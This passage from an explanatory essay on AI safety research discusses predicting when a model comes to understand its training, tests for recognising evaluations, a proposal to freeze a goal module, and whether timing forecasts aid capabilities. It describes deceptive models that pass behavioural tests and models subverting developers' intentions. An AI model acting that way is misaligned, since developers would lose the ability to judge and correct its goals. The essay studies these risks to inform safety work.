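Measuring the order is difficult because behaviour becomes less informative once a model understands its training. Before then, good behaviour is some evidence of good goals, but afterwards a deceptive model would behave the same way as one with good goals. A forecast of when that understanding will develop would therefore give developers a deadline for testing goals by behaviour. Developers could also test saved checkpoints later, but they would still need to know which ones came before the model understood its training.

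Developers could look for signs of whether a model understood how training works before it acquired the right goals. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The safety organisation Apollo Research will assess four claims at OpenAI, according to thezvi, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such attempts. These measurements would only partly settle which came first, because a model could recognise a test without understanding how training works, and could have the wrong goals even if training gave it no incentive for subversion.

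### Freezing a goal module

The AI Safety Camp team that tried to reproduce the experiment on modularly varying goals also sketched a way to use the order. Developers would first train a system too weak to cause harm or deceive them, and adjust it until it had the right goals. They would then find the weights that represent those goals, freeze them, and train the rest of the system until it was much more capable. They would also have to ensure that the system kept using the frozen goals during this second phase instead of developing new ones. The team highly doubted that this would work and presented it only to illustrate why it studied modularity.

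In the discussion that followed, a reader questioned whether freezing would add anything. If the weak system already had values that would generalise correctly, the reader argued, they should survive further training without it. The respondent answered that a system could protect its goals only if it understood its training, its own weights and gradient descent. A system too weak to deceive its developers would probably also be too weak to protect its goals. There might be a narrow range of ability in which a system could protect good goals but not yet hide bad ones, but the respondent rejected this as a basis for a security strategy.

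Freezing requires that the system's goals be in a separate module and that developers can find all of it. If other parts of the network can act as backups, they can still take over after one part is frozen. The frozen weights also depend on the rest of the network for their input. Suppose a goal module responds to a signal that means "the user approves". If further training changes the earlier layers so that the same signal means "the user has not noticed", the frozen weights will favour deception. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions continue to rotate after they form, so a change in the meaning of a module's inputs is a realistic concern. Developers would have to keep the meaning of those inputs stable as well as the weights.

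### Dangerous traits without a module

Timing predictions would be less useful for all these purposes if the traits that matter most don't have their own modules. Critics of developmental interpretability expect such traits to be spread over a large share of a model's parameters. These traits might develop without any transition, or through a huge number of tiny transitions that add up to smooth change. There is some evidence that broad traits can be diffuse. In OLMoE, information about moral content stayed spread across the experts, although this is weak evidence about deception.

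A trait may also combine ordinary skills. To deceive someone, a model might need to predict what that person believes, plan several steps ahead and keep its story consistent. Each skill has harmless uses, so its formation isn't a warning by itself, but it could help us estimate the earliest point at which deception is possible. If all three skills are necessary and the last forms at step 60,000, the model can't deceive people in this way before then. We couldn't predict from this how long afterwards it would begin to do so, or whether it ever would.

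The number of transitions could be a problem too. If a model formed 10,000 modules over a million steps, an alarm for new modules would go off every 100 steps on average. Researchers would need to know what each module did to decide which alarms to investigate, and they couldn't learn that just from detecting a change.

Proponents reply that transitions probably differ greatly in size. Researchers would find the large ones first, such as the onset of in-context learning, and would need more sensitive tools to see the small ones, so they would be unlikely to face too many at once. Proponents concede that the programme could fail if only a few transitions were large and all those relevant to safety were too small to study with reasonable resources. The known examples don't rule this out, because researchers found the most visible transitions first.

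### Would forecasts also speed up capabilities?

Knowing enough to predict when a useful skill will form often means knowing how to make it form sooner. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can be used to choose a batch size so that induction heads form after fewer tokens. Nam and colleagues' equation implies that a rare skill will form earlier if the training data contains more examples of it. Early signs of grokking could help developers decide which runs to abandon. None of these methods distinguishes between safe and dangerous skills.

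Timing predictions may help capabilities more easily than safety. A developer can speed up a desirable skill without understanding its circuit, by changing the data or training settings and checking whether the score improves. Someone using the same forecast for safety has to identify a dangerous structure, anticipate it early enough to act, and know which change to training would prevent it without producing something worse.

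The size of this risk depends on what researchers forecast. A method that predicts when a model will recognise tests would mostly help developers who want to test it before then. A general method for predicting when models learn skills would help every developer train models more cheaply. The existing formulas cover only a few simple circuits and artificial tasks, so their effect on capabilities is probably small, but that effect would grow as the formulas became more useful for safety.
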